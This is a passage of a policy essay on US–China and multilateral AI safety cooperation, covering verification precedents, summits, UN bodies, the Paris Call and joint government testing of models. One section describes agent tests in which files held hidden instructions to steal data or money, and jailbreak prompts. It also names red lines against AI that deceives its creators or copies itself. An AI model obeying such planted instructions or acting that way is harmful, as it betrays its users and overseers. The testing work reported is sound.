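Testing a model does not improve it, so the project mostly avoids the first risk, but it does poorly on the second. Testers try to get the best performance from a model, and their techniques can be useful elsewhere. For example, telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks. A precise score would also help anyone trying to build a dangerous model measure their progress.

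The project clearly fails on the third risk. A good set of questions shows which steps in making a pathogen are hardest for a novice, and the answers show how to get past them. Government specialists who helped write the questions would also reveal what they know and what worries them. The fourth risk is serious too, because each side's testers would have privileged access to the other's models and test systems.

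Secure test environments can keep the questions private, and Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations. The environments would reduce the third risk but leave much of the second and fourth. Dividing the work would be safer. The governments could agree on how to run such a study, including what help the comparison group gets and what result is unacceptable. Each could then test its own models with its own questions, but neither would know whether the other had run the test honestly.

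### The Joint Verification Experiment

The first case has a Cold War precedent. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had still not ratified it in 1988. American officials doubted that distant seismometers, the method the Soviet Union preferred, could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. They wanted to bury a cable near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and how fast the cable shortens shows how powerful the explosion was.

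The two countries tried out the methods together in 1988. On August 17, Soviet scientists measured the yield of an American explosion at the Nevada Test Site. On September 14, American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. Both sides measured the shock wave at close range and recorded the explosions with seismometers. In June 1990 they signed a new protocol to the treaty that provided for both methods, with safeguards to stop visitors' equipment from picking up details of the bomb's design. The treaty came into force that December. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test in October, so American teams never used either method on a Soviet explosion under the treaty.

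Bucknall and colleagues say that the experiment helped arms control progress. It gave both governments a method they had seen work, but relations were already improving, and in December 1987 the two had signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of missiles. The comparison with AI is also imperfect. Both countries already knew how to build nuclear weapons, and an explosion shakes the ground even if it is undeclared. A training run can be much easier to hide, and the leading developer has more to lose if visitors learn how the run works.

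### When safety research also improves capabilities

Some critics of cooperation argue that safety research cannot be separated from research that makes AI more powerful. Their best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. This can make a model less likely to give harmful answers, but it also makes the model more useful.

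Not all safety technology has this effect. In the early 1960s, according to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States shared basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. These locks make accidents less likely without making the bombs more destructive, and the early designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. A method for counting AI chips resembles the locks, whereas a method for making AI agents more reliable is more like human feedback.

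*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) argues that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what researchers learn often serves everyone "at little to no competitive cost". But it also describes worries about reliability and security as a main obstacle to the adoption of AI agents. If so, a country that shares a solution to these problems helps its rival sell and use agents. The argument that sharing does little competitive harm is more convincing for the paper's other examples, such as risk thresholds and some verification methods.

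Refusing to cooperate may protect little, though, if researchers would publish the same result anyway. Since 2017, American researchers have co-authored more with Chinese researchers than with those of any other foreign country. A government also has reason not to pursue research, even alone, if it would create abilities too dangerous for anyone to have. The objection to cooperating is most serious for unpublished methods of controlling advanced AI, which may be among the most valuable results of safety research. Rivals could still share evidence that a method had failed while keeping their training techniques secret.

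### Xiao Qian's agenda for US–China talks

A subject can be technically safe for rivals to work on but politically impossible. Xiao Qian, the deputy head of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, gives more weight to the politics in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). She proposes organising the talks around three kinds of risk.

She considers misuse by non-state actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation and would begin with cyberattacks and biological misuse. Experts from both countries already discuss many of these issues, so she thinks the main obstacles are political. Her proposals include protected categories of critical infrastructure and voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities.

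Her second subject is malfunctions of frontier models. She sees room for agreement on testing methods, incident reporting and responsible release, and suggests a technical working group that meets regularly. Her third is systemic risks, meaning wider effects on society, such as harm to children and job losses. Although she lists these third, she thinks they may be the least politically sensitive and so the easiest place to show goodwill.

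Xiao takes the three categories from the International AI Safety Report but limits the first, misuse, to non-state actors. The report's own category covers any intentional use of AI to cause harm, according to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Xiao's version leaves out hacking by governments, which is much of what Washington and Beijing fear from each other. Her list of unacceptable cyber activities would protect little unless governments respected it too.

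The screen suggests changes within each of her categories. Lists of forbidden activities are protocols and reveal little. Governments could agree on safeguards against biological misuse but should avoid writing a joint test. Work on malfunctions could start with definitions and reporting rules before moving on to the models. Because child protection is safe to discuss, cooperation on it is weak evidence of whether a government would keep to a limit on dangerous models.

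Xiao also asks both sides to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. American officials might see this as a concession in exchange for talks, since most of the recent restrictions she mentions are American. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials said the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably hope to learn similar things about the United States.

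### What scientists have agreed, and what governments did with it

Scientists have found it easier to agree than governments have. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together Chinese and Western researchers and policy experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, on the IDAIS website, records the first four meetings. Tsinghua AIR, a Chinese university institute, published the London statement in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

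| Meeting | Main points of agreement |
|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | A ban on AI that copies or improves itself without human control, seeks power, deceives its creators, helps build weapons of mass destruction or conducts cyberattacks |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements, safety guarantees for advanced AI, and research into verification |
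| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety evaluations by developers, and limits on AI behaviour that others can verify |
| London, April 2026 | Joint recognition of the threat from AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The London statement is consistent with the result of the screen. Its signatories want leading AI countries to build "domestic capacity" to test models for dangerous biological abilities, but they do not propose a joint biological test. They also want international coordination on screening orders for synthetic DNA.

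The 2025 Singapore Consensus came from a larger meeting. More than 100 experts from 11 countries contributed, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article from the Singaporean hosts. They agreed on priorities for research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. The 2026 edition added research into society's ability to withstand failures and misuse. It also cites the 2025 paper by Bucknall and colleagues in favor of cooperation between competitors, and compares AI safety to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus share safety information. That citation is not independent support for the paper's conclusions, because Bucknall contributed to the new edition and his co-author Sören Mindermann was one of its lead writers.

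Several governments have shown interest. Contributors to the 2026 edition included staff from public bodies in Singapore, India, Britain, Japan, South Korea and the European Union, and from a research academy under China's industry ministry. They took part as individuals, and the list includes nobody from an American government agency. Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, had called for an update and for better testing tools at a summit in India earlier that year, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. Singapore and South Korea, which are not rivals, have also jointly tested whether AI agents leak data, according to Singapore AISI's web page for the 2026 Consensus.

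The evidence from China is mostly about access to leaders and official language. The dialogues' organisers say that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the 2024 red lines, but they have an interest in saying so. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter from a Chinese AI safety organisation, reports that Hinton met a member of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, in 2025. A governance plan released the same month at a state-backed conference in Shanghai included shared platforms for safety testing. Concordia AI doubted the plan's practical effect because no government body had publicly taken responsibility for it.

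The scientists' statements did not keep official talks between Washington and Beijing going. Xiao notes that the two governments held no official AI dialogue for more than two years after May 2024, while the scientists issued three joint statements. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the governments proposed notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. The Venice signatories had asked for emergency agreements two years earlier, but by 2026 a series of serious incidents had given officials their own reasons to propose this. Governments have done much less on enforcement. In October, researchers were still asking them to create a body that could make developers comply with safety standards, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety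 standards* (2026).

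## Choosing whether to work with a rival, a group of allies or all states

A government that has found a subject it can safely cooperate on still has to choose its partners. It can work only with its main rival, join a group that admits only states that meet certain conditions, or use a forum open to every state.

| Format | Trust it needs | What it can decide | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
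| Talks between two rivals | Depends on the subject: little for a hotline, a great deal for a limit on training | Limits on the most powerful AI, if the two lead the field | One side walks out, or both settle for promises that nobody can check |
| Club with entry conditions | High, but members have already given some proof of good faith | Common tests, shared secrets, access to chips | Members distrust the strongest one, or outsiders feel threatened |
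| Forum open to all | Little, because it seldom binds anyone | Shared facts, definitions and principles | States agree only on what nobody objects to |

An agreement with more partners can require more trust in each one. In the earlier example, a state had to be 67% sure that its one partner would cooperate. Suppose instead that ten states make the agreement and a single cheat would spoil it. If each of a state's nine partners is 95% likely to comply, and they decide independently, the chance that all nine comply is 0.95⁹, or 63%, which is below the 67% needed. Each partner would have to be about 95.6% likely to comply, or 99.8% in an agreement among all 193 members of the United Nations.

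The problem is smaller for frontier AI because few states can build the most dangerous systems. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. An agreement between the two would cover about 90% of that computing power, but it would leave out countries that have few chips and could still do harm with a stolen or open-weight model.

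### What an entry condition does

Kydd examined entry conditions in a 2001 article on NATO enlargement. After the Cold War, the alliance expected applicants from central and eastern Europe to put their armed forces under civilian control and settle disputes with their neighbours. Hungary and Romania, which both wanted to join, signed a treaty in 1996 covering their border and the treatment of minorities. Meeting such conditions worked as a costly signal, because a government that meant to go on quarrelling with its neighbours would have found them hard to accept.

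A flat fee would not sort applicants in this way. With the payoffs used earlier, an honest state gains 2 by moving from no agreement to mutual cooperation, while an untrustworthy state gains 4 by joining and then exploiting the others, so it would pay any fee that an honest state would. Suppose instead that members must accept independent inspection of their AI laboratories, which reduces an honest state's gain by 1 and an untrustworthy state's by 5. The honest state would still gain 1 by joining, but the untrustworthy state would lose 1 and so stay out.

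*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a club along these lines. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and countries without a certificate could not import the most advanced chips. Access to these chips is valuable, and members could withhold it because many of the steps in making them each depend on only one to three companies in the world. The club would lose this leverage over any country that learned to make good enough chips itself.

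Kydd also found that NATO's enlargement built trust with its new members but damaged trust with Russia, which saw a military alliance moving towards its borders. A chip club with selective membership could damage trust with China in the same way. American rules already stop Chinese companies from buying the best chips, so Beijing might see certification as a way to make the ban permanent. Members could reduce this fear by publishing conditions that China could meet and promising to admit any country that met them. China would still have to believe that Washington would sell it the chips once it was certified.

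### The AI summits

Britain hosted the first in a series of AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Hosts invite the participants, but the guest lists have grown so long that later summits resemble an open forum.

| Summit | Main text | Who signed | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Declaration on the risks of frontier AI | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | None among the leading AI countries |
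| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders' declaration, and a ministers' statement that covers risk thresholds | 10 countries and the EU for the first, 27 and the EU for the second | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India | United States, Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration on spreading AI's benefits, with voluntary commitments | More than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States, Britain and China | None among the leading AI countries |

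The most specific promise in the series came from companies. In Seoul, 16 developers, one of them Chinese, agreed to state what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level.

The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris statement, apparently for different reasons. JD Vance, the American vice president, told the summit that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" (Fuelle and Lang, 2025, *Navigating the new reality of international AI policy*). The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. One government can therefore reject a text because it seems to invite regulation, while another rejects it because it is too vague.

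A year later the United States did sign the summit declaration in New Delhi, but its position had hardly changed. Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, told delegates that his government rejected global governance of AI. *Allies and partners* (Scott and Pan, 2026) describes how he also used the summit to present a programme for exporting American AI. The United States could sign and still take these positions because the declaration was not binding, which also makes a signature on it a poor signal of a state's intentions.

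The number of signatories roughly tripled between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, while the subject moved from the dangers of frontier models to the spread of AI. Some of the growth reflects longer guest lists. Still, summit planners will probably have to choose between a text on frontier risks and a very long list of signatories.

### The United Nations

The UN now has one body for establishing facts about AI and another for discussing them. The first, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members from all five UN regions. Yoshua Bengio and the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa co-chair it. The General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the members in February 2026, with the United States and Paraguay against.

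The panel presented its first report in July. According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel found that the length of software task AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling those agents lagged behind. It also warned that by the time the evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. The panel made no policy recommendations because its chairs thought these would politicise its work. This restraint is useful where trust is low, because two rivals can accept the same estimate of a risk without accepting each other's motives or worrying that agreement commits them to a policy.

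Governments discussed the report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. All 193 member states could take part, along with companies, researchers and campaigners. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The EU's representative asked for a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

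Preparations for the forum drew more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help with skills, computing power and institutions, while most other groups put safety first. Many countries have no frontier developers to restrain, so an agreement that all 193 states would welcome would probably be largely about access to AI. A government that wants limits on dangerous models may have to offer chips or training in return.

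Speaking in Barbados on November 23, 2026, at the end of a special summit on AI safety, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. He suggested starting with agreement on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries also needed common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", in the words of Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

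The deadline looks very hard to meet. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so a successor would have to carry the proposal through. The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027 and has no mandate for any session after that. The summit in Barbados ended with a call for investment in AI capacity in poorer countries. The United States prefers a different approach, and in September President Trump brought together AI executives who signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

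Chatham House, a research institute in London, sees a deeper problem in the UN's habit of deciding by consensus, which limits a text to what the least willing state will accept. Voting avoids this problem, as the appointment of the panel showed, but a General Assembly vote cannot make the United States or China limit its companies.

Some useful work does not require such power. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?*, written after the Geneva meeting, argues that technical cooperation can proceed even when political agreement is slow. Its examples include common categories for reporting AI failures and ways for national institutes to exchange testing methods. An open forum is especially suited to developing common categories, because they become more useful as more countries adopt them and no country loses much if another ignores them.

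### The G7 and the Paris Call

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies that meets with the EU, has no entry condition related to AI. In 2023 it produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers through its Hiroshima process, and companies can now report how they follow it. The leaders' 2025 statement on AI was mostly about adoption and growth. At Évian in France in June 2026, the leaders had lunch with executives from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They discussed sharing information about incidents and adopted commitments on protecting children online. Tanner and colleagues observe that the final texts did not mention the Hiroshima reporting system, although it had been updated a month before.

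These countries have cooperated for half a century, so fear of betrayal can hardly explain such modest results. The members want different things from AI policy, and trust does not resolve those differences. Trust between them has also weakened. Scott and Pan describe a fear among American allies that Washington could shut down AI systems they depend on, as with a "kill switch", to force a diplomatic concession. They recommend that the United States promise continuity of service and let allies supply part of the technology. Letting allies supply part of the technology would reassure them more than a promise, because they could withhold their part in response to a shutdown.

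On November 9, 2026, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, tried a looser grouping that included companies as full signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. A later list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but no longer includes the Japanese company Sakana AI. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion.

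The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also promised to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and share information about serious incidents. Developers promised to disclose known risks and to keep the ability to shut a model down, even during training. They also agreed to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which could allow them to refuse it.

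None of these promises has a deadline, and the text sets no level of risk at which a developer must stop. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, said the declaration was too weak. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version list verification among the matters that need immediate results, but the Canadian version omits the word.

The Paris Call has no entry condition that separates serious members from others. It remained open to new endorsements, and signatories agreed to comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. A state whose authorities have set or recognised none gives up nothing by signing. However, three of the largest American AI companies made public promises under the declaration, even though their government did not join. The signatories could make membership a better sign of seriousness by setting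 a deadline for the first published evaluations and removing anyone who missed it.

### What Washington and Beijing can accept

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, are missing from the Paris Call, and Chatham House argues that neither can currently accept an enforceable agreement. The United States has most of the leading companies and can regulate them itself, so it has no incentive to accept limits from abroad. China cannot agree to verification that would give outsiders access to its companies' model weights and training methods. Both also hope that winning the race will give them an advantage no rival could match. Chatham House expects lasting rules only after a crisis, when doing nothing has become worse for states than coordinating.

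The argument about China rules out inspections of weights and training methods, but not some proposed checks that would confirm only how much computing power a developer used. The argument about the United States is also incomplete, because American law can restrain American companies but not foreign models that attack American networks, which an agreement might address. The point about the race is more persuasive. If both governments prefer winning to mutual restraint, as it implies, trust alone cannot support an agreement.

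Chatham House wrote before September 2026, when the two governments agreed on their incident channel and a regular dialogue. In November their presidents discussed military AI in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than a 2024 statement by Xi and President Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

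The Chinese account is more cautious. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination on AI risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it mentions no agreement on military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. An outsider would also struggle to check it, because a missile looks the same whether an officer studied the target or approved a machine's choice in two seconds.

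These talks show that Chatham House's description of a standstill is out of date, but they do not refute its claim about enforceable agreements, because the governments have accepted no inspections, penalties or limits on development. Bessent said that the understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. In the same week, his government tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips. The promise to keep humans in charge of major attacks also requires little sacrifice from either military, since commanders have their own reasons to want control, so it is weak evidence that either would keep a more demanding promise.

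### Whether middle powers should act first

If the two leading countries will not bind themselves, others such as Canada, France and Japan could begin without them. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, argued more generally at Davos in January 2026 that middle powers must act together or have the great powers dictate terms to them. Most of these countries are allies, so they can share AI test results that rivals would hide. They are also large markets, and a developer that wants to sell to their governments may accept conditions that Washington does not impose. If Chatham House is right that a crisis will have to come first, it would help to have working tests and reporting rules ready by then.

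Some middle powers also control parts of the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Netherlands could in principle refuse to let ASML supply factories whose customers ignore safety rules, but it relies on the United States for its defence and would be unlikely to try this alone.

The objection is that middle powers do not control frontier development. According to the UN panel, all countries other than the United States and China together have about a tenth of the largest AI supercomputers' computing power. Chatham House says middle powers have also become less willing to regulate strictly because they fear losing access to American or Chinese technology. The EU, which has the most ambitious AI law, has delayed its rules for high-risk systems by 16 months. Money is another constraint. Britain gave its AI safety institute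 £100 million over two years, which Chatham House says is less than the major private laboratories spend in a week.

The campaign against landmines shows what a group of states can achieve without the major powers. Canada and Norway led it in the 1990s, and more than 160 states joined the resulting treaty, although the United States, Russia and China did not. Members could carry out most of the treaty themselves by destroying their own mines. A ban on dangerous AI training would achieve much less if the countries that do most of the training stayed out. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently withdrawn from the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia, which never joined.

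Limits on training the most advanced AI systems need the participation of the United States and China, so middle powers have more to gain by starting with measures that work without those two countries, such as common tests for the AI systems their governments buy.

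## Agreeing on safety standards and accepting each other's tests

A common test helps a government only if it believes the results another country's testers report. In other industries, states have usually come to accept each other's results in steps, starting with shared vocabulary and ending with mutual recognition, and relying on their partners for more at each step.

| Step | What a state relies on its partner for | AI example |
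|---|---|---|
| Common terms | Using words in the agreed sense | EU–US list of AI terms, 2023 |
| Matching table | Describing its own requirements accurately | US–Singapore comparison of frameworks, 2023 |
| Common reporting form | Getting truthful answers from its companies | OECD reports under the Hiroshima Process, since 2025 |
| Joint testing | Competent testers who protect what they learn | Three exercises by a network of government institutes, 2024–25 |
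| Accredited assessors | Removing assessors who are careless or biased | ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, which cover management only |
| Mutual recognition | Testing strictly when nobody is watching, even its own companies | None for the safety of frontier models |

### Terms, matching tables and reporting forms

Agreeing on terms takes hardly any trust, because each side can see whether the other uses them as agreed. In 2023, American and European officials published shared definitions of 65 AI terms. Close partners still use different words for some things. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that NIST, the American standards agency, calls drawing out a model's best performance "performance optimisation", while an international network of government institutes calls it "capability elicitation".

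The next step is a table that matches each requirement in one country's rules with its counterpart in another's. In October 2023, NIST and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published one linking NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework to AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework. A company that has followed one framework can use the table to see how much of the other it has already covered. Each government has to trust only that the other's published text matches what it asks of companies in practice.

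Two frameworks can match even if neither requires good evidence. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) sorts governance frameworks by the kind of evidence they generally accept. It puts Singapore's framework and the AI recommendation of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, at the behavioural level, where assessors see what a model does in tests but not its internal workings or its developer's records. If the paper is right that such evidence cannot verify the safety claims governments now want checked, both frameworks have this weakness, and aligning them perfectly would not fix it.

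In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting system for the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct. Companies answer the same questions about how they identify risks, test models and protect them, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations filed the first reports that April. Standard questions make it easier to notice what a company has left out. But the OECD does not check the answers, so a government that uses the reports is trusting foreign companies more than foreign governments.

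### The network of testing institutes

Most joint testing between governments takes place in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists the network's ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

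The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that the members had changed the network's name after a meeting in San Diego in late 2025 and made Britain the coordinator. Fuelle and Lang note that the British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year. The network's remit is the science of measuring what advanced AI can do. It doesn't license models, and its findings don't bind its members.

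### One model, three sets of scores

The network's first joint test was deliberately easy. In October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, on public sets of questions. Nobody had to reveal a secret model or a secret test. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published these scores:

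| Test | American team | British team | Singaporean team |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (% correct) | 96.4 | 94.8 | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 |
| Reading comprehension (score out of 100) | 82.7 | 73.3 | 77.5 |

The gap in mathematics scores came from small technical differences in how the teams' software extracted the final answer from the model's text and in the limits the teams set on how long the model could reason. The teams found the cause by exchanging code and reading each other's records of the model's answers, after which the scores nearly agreed.

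For the reading comprehension test, the teams deliberately gave the model different instructions to see how much this affected the score. The Americans told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining their instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic ones. If all three governments had required a score of 80, the same model would have passed in the United States and failed in Britain and Singapore.

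A government that receives only a score from its partner doesn't know how to interpret it. The teams discussed registering their methods before future tests and agreeing on how to report negative results. They also tried reporting a range of scores across different instructions, which is more informative than any single score.

### Grading what a model says and does

Nine of the ten members, all except the United States, took part in the second and third exercises. The second took place in February 2025, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), and covered safety in different languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and put them to two open-weight models, Mistral Large from France and Google's Gemma 2 (Vij, Chua and colleagues, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2026).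 The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and "jailbreaking", in which a user tries to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. Another AI model graded the answers, and then people graded them too.

The automated grader often missed answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. One prompt asked whether the user could run a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man at a stated address. The model advised checking the law but also explained what condition the hair had to be in. The automated grader accepted the answer as factual, while the human grader rejected it because it seemed to encourage the test.

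Grading was even harder when the tests involved AI agents. In the third exercise, Singapore led tests of fraud and leaks of personal information. The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) dates the exercise's report to July 2025. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that two agents each attempted 156 tasks per language, using simulated tools. Some tasks were openly malicious, while others were harmless but led the agent to a file with hidden instructions to steal data or money.

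The larger agent passed about 46% of the tasks and the smaller one about 23%. These figures reflect both safety and competence, because an agent could fail either by acting unsafely or by botching a harmless task. In the English tests, agents failed to carry out roughly 30% of the harmless tasks.

The two automated graders disagreed with people on 15 to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language. People also disagreed among themselves, for example on whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Two countries could run the same test and reach opposite verdicts unless they first agreed on how to judge such cases.

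Britain led a separate set of hacking tests. British, Australian and EU teams tested two open models on 40 hard exercises and 79 easier ones, changing one setting at a time. Changing the instructions or removing one of the agents' tools made no significant difference. Making the output more random reduced one model's success but didn't change the other's. The choice of exercises affected the results most, mainly because one set was much harder.

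Each model made ten attempts at every exercise. On the easier set, one model solved 45 of the 79 exercises on some attempts but not others, and the second did the same on 39. A tester who tried each exercise only once could therefore have missed an ability that another tester found. The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so five would be a reasonable minimum in an agreement on tests of this kind.

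In July 2026 the network published its first shared guidance, the document that NAAIMES wrote for independent evaluators. Under the guidance, evaluators should score answers by the same criteria whenever they compare models. They may vary the instructions to find the best each model can do, provided they record every change. The guidance covers only tests that a computer grades. It leaves out agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, studies of how much a model helps its users, and the interpretation of results. Governments worried about dangerous models need guidance on most of these omitted topics. UK AISI says the network will cover agents next.

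### Assessors that other countries can believe

Governments can't test every product themselves, so in many industries they rely on private assessors. An accreditation body checks that the assessors are competent and independent, and it can withdraw its approval. A state that accepts foreign assessors has to trust the foreign accreditation body to withdraw approval from a lenient assessor, even if the leniency was towards an important national company.

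In AI, this system mainly covers how companies manage risk. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage AI risks, including who is responsible for them and how they are reviewed. Accredited private firms audit companies against the standard, and Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. Customers abroad can recognise the certificate, which shows that the company has a process for dealing with risk, but not that any of its models passed a safety test.

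Standards for assessors of frontier models are only starting to appear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a proposal by Hadfield and Clark for governments to license private verifiers, and a standard called AEF-1 from an industry group, the AI Evaluator Forum. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company they assess.

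Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that disclosure is not enough, because an auditor who hopes for repeat business has a reason to be kind. They want ways of paying auditors that do not depend on the company under audit, and a body with government backing that can discipline auditors. They also propose four levels of assurance, so that anyone reading an audit knows how much it could have missed:

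| Level | Length and access | What the auditors can detect | Rough cost | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of the system from outside, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months; some access to models' inner workings, logs and staff | Carelessness, and results the company chose selectively | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
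| 3, high | Years; full access to models, training data and decisions | Most concealment, including large undeclared training runs | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues say the costs are very uncertain, and the dates for the top two levels assume that large investments begin soon. They recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

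The fourth level is not yet feasible because its auditors have to assume that the company, possibly with a government's help, is trying to fool them. They can't trust the company's computer records, so the chips would have to produce evidence of what they ran. Auditors would also take some chips apart to look for tampering, and several teams with no ties to one another would repeat the work.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the hardware checks a treaty would need most are the least developed. For chips that meter their own use, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for wide deployment. A trial at one or two sites might therefore be possible by late 2027, but a treaty that covers a whole industry is unlikely by then.

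A government can choose an audit level based on what it fears from its partner. Allies worry mostly about careless work, which a second-level audit can often expose. If a government fears that a rival will deceive it, it needs a fourth-level audit, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that checking American–Chinese cooperation on safety standards may ultimately require one. Until audits reach that level, a report from a rival's laboratory is useful evidence of the laboratory's competence but much weaker evidence of its honesty.

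### The EU–US agreement on medicine inspections

No states have agreed to accept each other's safety tests of frontier models. The Beijing-based World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries on public evidence up to August 2026. More than half had fairly stable arrangements for taking part in international work on AI governance and standards. Fewer than 30% had such arrangements for recognising certificates, settling disputes and enforcing rules across borders, which the report combines into one indicator. Fewer than 40% had them for adversarial testing and safety audits, so many of the 24 would struggle to judge a partner's test even if they wanted to accept it.

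Medicine shows how long it can take friendly states to recognize each other's inspections. In 1998 the EU and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement covering several kinds of product. For medicines, each side would rely on the other's inspections of drug factories instead of sending its own inspectors. The agreement gave them three years to confirm that their inspection systems were equivalent.

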